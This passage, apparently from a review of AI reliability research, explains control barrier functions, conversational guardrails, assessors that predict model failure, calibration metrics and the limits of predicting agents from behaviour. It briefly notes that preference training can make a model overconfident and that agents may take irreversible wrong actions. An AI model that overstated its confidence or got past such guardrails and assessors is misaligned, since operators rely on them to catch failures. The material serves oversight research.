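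The result assumes that δ is the same for every attempt, regardless of the outcomes of earlier attempts. Dantas and colleagues report 90,000 trials that closely match the formula, but these trials used no language model. A program drew the number of attempts at random from the distribution the formula assumes, so the match confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence about real models.

Real tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose attempts succeed 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the rest. The average success rate is 50%, so the formula gives eight attempts, but the true average is about 22 because the hard tasks take 40 attempts each on average. After three failures at the first stage, the task is almost certainly hard, and the next attempt has about a 10% chance of success instead of 50%. If the model can never solve some tasks, no number of attempts is enough for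 them. The values of δ that Dantas and colleagues take from other studies are mostly success rates averaged over many tasks, so they don't show how much difficulty varies between tasks.

The chance of success can also change between attempts. It may rise if the model receives the verifier's error message, but a deterministic model given the same prompt again will fail in the same way.

Their formula for setting time limits is also wrong under their own assumptions. With δ = 0.5, it gives a probability below 1% of needing more than ten attempts. But more than ten are needed whenever the first ten include three or fewer successes, and the probability of that is about 17%, the same as getting at most three heads in ten coin tosses. An operator who relied on this formula would run out of time far more often than expected. It is safer to measure how often real tasks are unsolved after each number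 of attempts and to have a fallback for the tasks that remain unsolved.

### Sequences of actions

A series of actions can lead to harm even if each of them seems acceptable. Control engineers prevent this with control barrier functions. Such a function, h, gives every state of the system a number that is at least 0 if the state is safe. The software permits only actions for which

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state),

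where γ is a chosen number between 0 and 1. If h starts at 0 or above, it can never become negative, so the system stays safe for any number of steps.

Suppose a model controls the inflow to a reservoir whose water must stay below 10 metres. Let h be 10 minus the level, and let γ be 0.25, so that h may fall by at most a quarter in each step. At a level of 8 metres, h is 2 and must be at least 1.5 after the next step, so the water may rise by at most 0.5 metres. If the model outputs an inflow that would raise the water by a metre, the software reduces the inflow so that the water rises by only 0.5 metres. The next rise can be at most 0.375 metres, and the permitted rise keeps shrinking as the water approaches the limit.

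The guarantee holds only if a permitted action is always available. If heavy rain can raise the water by 0.6 metres even with the inflow shut, no action meets the condition at 8 metres. The designers must then choose a function that keeps more space free, based on the worst rain they consider possible. The guarantee also depends on accurate sensors. If the gauge reads 0.3 metres too low, the water can rise to 10.3 metres while every check passes. A safety margin of 0.3 metres prevents this only if the gauge never reads low by more than that.

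In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) apply ideas from robot control to conversations, even though no instrument measures a conversation's state. They focus on gradual drift, such as a tutoring system's explanations slowly becoming too advanced for the pupil. In their framework, Grounded Observer, one model proposes a response and a second evaluates it against rules that people can change without retraining either model. The system can then block the response, request a new one or redirect the conversation. They have used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools.

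Ramnauth and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee, because the system can only estimate the state of a conversation and social norms are hard to turn into precise rules. A safe fallback is also harder to find for a conversation than for a reservoir. Their example is a system that offers calming techniques in a clinic's waiting room, where a generic response could make a patient more distressed. A standard message that is harmless in most conversations could therefore do harm in the ones where the system needs a fallback.

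## Predicting from the request whether the model will succeed

A checker can act only after the model has produced an output, and for many tasks nobody has a reliable checker. If an operator could predict from the request alone that a model will probably fail, they could send the request to a person or a different model. This prediction requires only records of which past requests the model handled well and which it didn't, not a formal specification.

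### A definition of predictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, first posted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2026, proposes a research field devoted to such forecasts. A predictor takes a description of the request i, the system s and the user u, and gives a probability for an outcome V, such as a correct or safe response. The unpredictability of a system is the average error of the best predictor available:

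Q = the minimum, over all predictors p̂ in F, of E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)].

F is the set of predictors that someone has the resources to build, v is the actual outcome, and S is a penalty for inaccurate forecasts. A common choice for S is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

The six imaginary driving systems mentioned earlier all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. Someone who forecasts 62.5% for every journey gets an average Brier score of 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234, on each system. For two of the systems, a simple curve based on how winding or how foggy the road is forecasts much better. For two others, the forecast needs both features. The last two are hard to predict with such curves, though a more complicated pattern may exist. A system may therefore seem unpredictable only because nobody has found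 the right features yet.

Random sampling limits how accurately any feature of the request can predict success. If a model succeeds on 70% of attempts at the same request, even the best forecast, a 70% chance of success, has an average Brier score of 0.21 on that request.

### Should predictability come before performance?

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should prioritize predictability over performance. The obvious objection is that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless. Average forecast error can also make a poor system look good. Suppose a classifier sends every customer complaint to the same department and is right 15% of the time. Forecasting a 15% chance of success for every complaint gives a Brier score of 0.13, much better than the 0.234 for the cars.

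The paper acknowledges this objection and suggests several ways to balance performance and predictability. One is to plot the two against each other and consider only systems that no other system beats on both. Another is the validity envelope, the largest set of conditions in which average performance is at least ω and average forecast error is at most σ. If ω is 99%, a system that always fails has an empty envelope. The envelope answers the objection better than the plot does because it gives credit only for predictable success.

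As with the two power-grid models described earlier, a recognisable failure pattern is most useful when there is a fallback. If specialists can take over, a model that solves 70% of requests and fails predictably on the rest may be a better choice than one that solves 90% with scattered failures, although the specialists must handle the other 30%. Without specialists, the more accurate model is more useful unless wrong answers do serious damage.

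Making a model simpler doesn't necessarily make its success easier to predict. We can know which department the complaint classifier will choose, but to predict whether that choice will be right, we have to know where the complaint belongs, which is the problem the classifier was supposed to solve.

### Training an assessor

To build an assessor, a developer runs the model on many requests, records which ones it got right, and describes each request by features such as its length, its format or the number of solved examples in the prompt. The developer then trains a classifier to predict success from these features and tests it on requests that weren't in its training data.

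*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports an early experiment with four versions of GPT-3 that converted messy data into standard formats. The assessor was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Rejecting every request to which it gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. For every 1,000 requests, this rule reduced the number answered to about 786 and the number answered correctly from 552 to 544, so accuracy among the answers rose from 55.2% to 69.2%.

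About 4% of the rejected requests would have succeeded, although the assessor had given each of them less than a 1% chance. It was therefore good at finding likely failures but too pessimistic about them. Two separate measures capture these qualities:

- **Discrimination** is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.
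- **Calibration** is how closely the forecasts match actual success rates. To measure it, testers group similar forecasts, compare each group's average forecast with its success rate, and average the differences. The result is the calibration error.

A rejection rule needs both good discrimination and good calibration, because poor discrimination makes it reject the wrong requests and poor calibration puts its threshold in the wrong place. Labelled examples can correct the threshold, as in conformal prediction, but this can't improve how the predictor ranks requests.

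Simple features can predict success well. In a contest in which AI agents searched a simulated arena for rewards, forecasts based only on the average success rate of all agents had a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate reduced the score to 0.176. Adding the reward's size, distance and position reduced it to 0.154, nearly as good as the 0.148 achieved with every available feature.

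For agents that write software, one useful feature is the time a human expert would need. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes results from HCAST, a collection of software and cybersecurity tasks, in which success falls along a smooth curve as this time increases. In the simplest version of such a curve,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + t/h),

where t is the expert's time and h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is ten hours, this gives a 50% chance on a ten-hour task but 99% only on tasks of about six minutes or less. Real curves can be steeper. An agent's ability to do long tasks half the time therefore says little about which tasks an operator could leave to it unchecked.

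### Scales for what a request demands

Assessors often predict poorly on new kinds of request because they rely on features that matter only in the training data. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to find features that apply to any text task. They wrote 18 scales for rating a request's demands from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven concern cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five concern knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the request is and how much work it requires. A separate feature measures how hard the answer is to guess, since multiple-choice answers are easier to guess than others.

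For example, in one story Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for it may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Ten easy additions require little reasoning but more work. If a model gets each sum right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks on the scales. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions. For each scale, they estimated a model's ability as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a request demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the request demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. Comparing demands with abilities gives a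 reason for the forecast as well as a probability.

To forecast success, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each model on the demand levels. They compared it with a random forest that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the words in the question, and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to predict success from the text. The table shows AUROC and calibration error, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

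| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.747 / 0.037 |
| Embeddings | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.480 / 0.114 |
| Trained Llama model | 0.840 / 0.043 | 0.788 / 0.075 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the trained Llama model separated successes from failures as well as the demand-level assessor did, but it was less well calibrated and took 300 hours to train for each model assessed, compared with four seconds for the demand-level assessor. The demand levels had a clearer advantage on benchmarks that the assessors had never seen, where predictions from the embeddings were slightly worse than guessing.

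Microsoft's research summary *ADeLe* claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. This figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the forecasts are right.

OpenAI's o1 answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, and its assessor had an AUROC of 0.853 on familiar tasks. If the forecasts for successes and failures follow normal distributions with the same spread, an operator who wants to catch 90% of the failures has to reject about half of all requests, and the error rate among the rest falls from 15.7% to 3.1%. Under the same assumption, on new benchmarks, where the AUROC was 0.710, the operator has to reject 72% of requests, and the error rate among the rest is 5.7%.

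Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline on new benchmarks to gaps in the data. The 63 tasks don't cover every combination of demands, and they include few questions that are too hard for the best models. More varied questions may therefore improve the forecasts, but future requests may not resemble them. The operator also needs a language model to rate each request on all the scales, which may take more computation than answering an easy request.

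Rare failures are a greater problem for safety. An assessor learns from examples of failure, and a model that fails on one request in 10,000 would fail only once or twice on a collection of this size. The scales also measure what a model can do, and a very capable model may still give a harmful response. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* discusses extending the method to propensities, or what a model tends to do.

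Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the study in *Nature*. Its supplement adds comparisons with other classifications of tasks, including a single scale for general difficulty, and with ratings by other language models.

### Asking the model, or reading its internal state

A model's own confidence can also predict whether it will succeed. In the GPT-3 experiment, the models' confidence was a slightly better predictor than the assessor. For the largest version, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.096 for the model's confidence and 0.125 for the assessor. But an operator had to run the model to get its confidence, whereas the operator could use the assessor to reject a request before running the model.

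These models are several generations old, and later training can change how reliable a model's confidence is. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which found that the model was much worse calibrated after training on human preferences. If people prefer confident answers, such training may reward unjustified confidence. A confidence score is also usually about whether an answer is correct, so an operator who wants to predict toxicity or cost needs another predictor.

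For agents, Rabanser and colleagues record the stated confidence on each task and calculate its calibration, its AUROC and its Brier score. The three can disagree. Suppose an agent solves 60 out of 100 tasks:

| Confidence the agent states | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 60% on every task | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 50% on tasks it solves, 30% on tasks it fails | 0.42 | 1 | 0.19 |

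The predictions in the second row are perfectly calibrated but don't help the user choose which results to check. Those in the third row have the worst calibration, but a user who noticed the pattern could accept every result with a prediction above 40% and never accept a failure. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to separate successes from failures. AUROC measures only the separation, so it is also useful to a user who needs a threshold.

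Confidence stated at the end of a task can help a user decide whether to accept the agent's report, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted the wrong files. The operator needs a forecast before an irreversible action, based on the request or the steps so far.

A probe can forecast whether the model will succeed as soon as the model has processed the prompt, before it generates any output. The probe is a small classifier that takes the model's hidden state as input, and developers train it on requests for which they already know whether the model succeeded. A forecast takes about as much compute as one forward pass. The hidden state may contain information about what the model has learned that the request alone does not reveal. But a probe requires access to the model's internals and may stop working when further training changes them.

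The supplement by Zhou and colleagues describes other methods that need internal access. One, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. Another adds an "I don't know" token to the vocabulary and trains the model to use it. According to the supplement, many such methods take a lot of computation. An external assessor doesn't need internal access, and it can also learn from other models' results. If stronger models fail on a type of request, a weaker one probably will too.

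### Can people predict failures?

People already predict informally whether a model will succeed when they decide what to ask a chatbot. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared the performance of GPT and LLaMA models with how difficult people found the tasks. According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, people's difficulty ratings predicted the models' performance well, but people didn't use this information well when they looked for errors. The models also made mistakes on tasks that people found easy, so restricting them to easy tasks would not have made them safe to use unchecked.

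Microsoft reports that reasoning models such as o1 and GPT-5 are better than earlier models at logic, mathematics and interpreting what a user wants, but still do worse as tasks become more demanding. A single model can score above 90% on one test of reasoning and below 15% on a more demanding one. These averages don't show whether a person would expect the errors that remain on easy tasks.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested people's expectations of AI performance in two online experiments and a trial with a parenting chatbot. According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, participants judged the AI as they would judge a person. They distrusted it after one mistake on a question they considered easy and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, roughly what someone would get by answering "50%" every time. A calibrated predictor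 would have scored 0.15. Many participants then gave the AI either every task or none, although giving it only some would have worked better.

One possible remedy is to show users an assessor's forecast, and another is to change the models. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues suggest penalising errors on easy tasks more heavily during training and teaching models to decline tasks beyond their abilities. This could make failures easier for people to anticipate, even if the models failed just as often.

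### What past behaviour can't determine

All these predictors learn from past behaviour, and two models that have behaved identically so far can behave differently in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how tightly past behaviour constrains what an agent will do, assuming the agent acts on an internal model of its environment. One of its proofs constructs an alternative internal model that fits everything observed but assigns extreme outcomes to unobserved situations.

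Suppose a delivery agent has worked on icy days and dry days in equal numbers and expects 80% of its deliveries to arrive on time on both. It may seem to believe that ice makes no difference. But its internal model might imply that every delivery on the dry days would have been late if the roads had been icy, and that every delivery on the icy days would have been on time if they had been dry. The expected success rate would then be

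0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 40% with ice on every day,

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 90% with no ice at all.

Swapping the two extreme outcomes gives an internal model in which ice helps by 50 percentage points instead. If the agent could pay to have the roads salted, it might do so under the first model but not under the second, and the operator can't tell from records of ordinary days which model the agent has. The range narrows if the operator assumes that icy and dry days are otherwise alike, or tests what the agent does when someone salts the roads on randomly chosen days.

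This limit matters in practice when an agent gets a new tool, new permissions or a new environment. It matters much less for an assessor whose future requests come from the same distribution as its training data, because predicting success there doesn't require knowing why the model succeeds. The result also assumes that the forecaster can observe only behaviour. The agent's internal state could provide more information if the forecaster could interpret it.

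Learning theory gives a related limit, called a mistake bound, on how many wrong predictions a forecaster can make. Suppose a model's failures follow one of a million possible rules, and the forecaster finds out after each request whether the model failed. If the forecaster always predicts what the majority of the remaining rules imply, each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of them, so the forecaster makes at most 19 mistakes, however many requests arrive.

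The bound doesn't limit when those mistakes happen. The nineteenth mistake could come after ten million correct predictions, on the one request where a failure is catastrophic. The bound also holds only if the true rule is on the list and the model follows it without randomness. If the list is infinite, there may be no bound. For example, a model might fail on every request above some unknown difficulty. If difficulty can take any value, an opponent can keep choosing requests close to that threshold and make the forecaster wrong every time.

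If requests were drawn at random, the same forecaster would quickly narrow down the threshold and rarely be wrong. The worst-case result is therefore a poor guide to how well an assessor will sort ordinary customer requests. It matters when an attacker chooses the requests, or when a single wrong forecast would do too much damage for anyone to learn from it.
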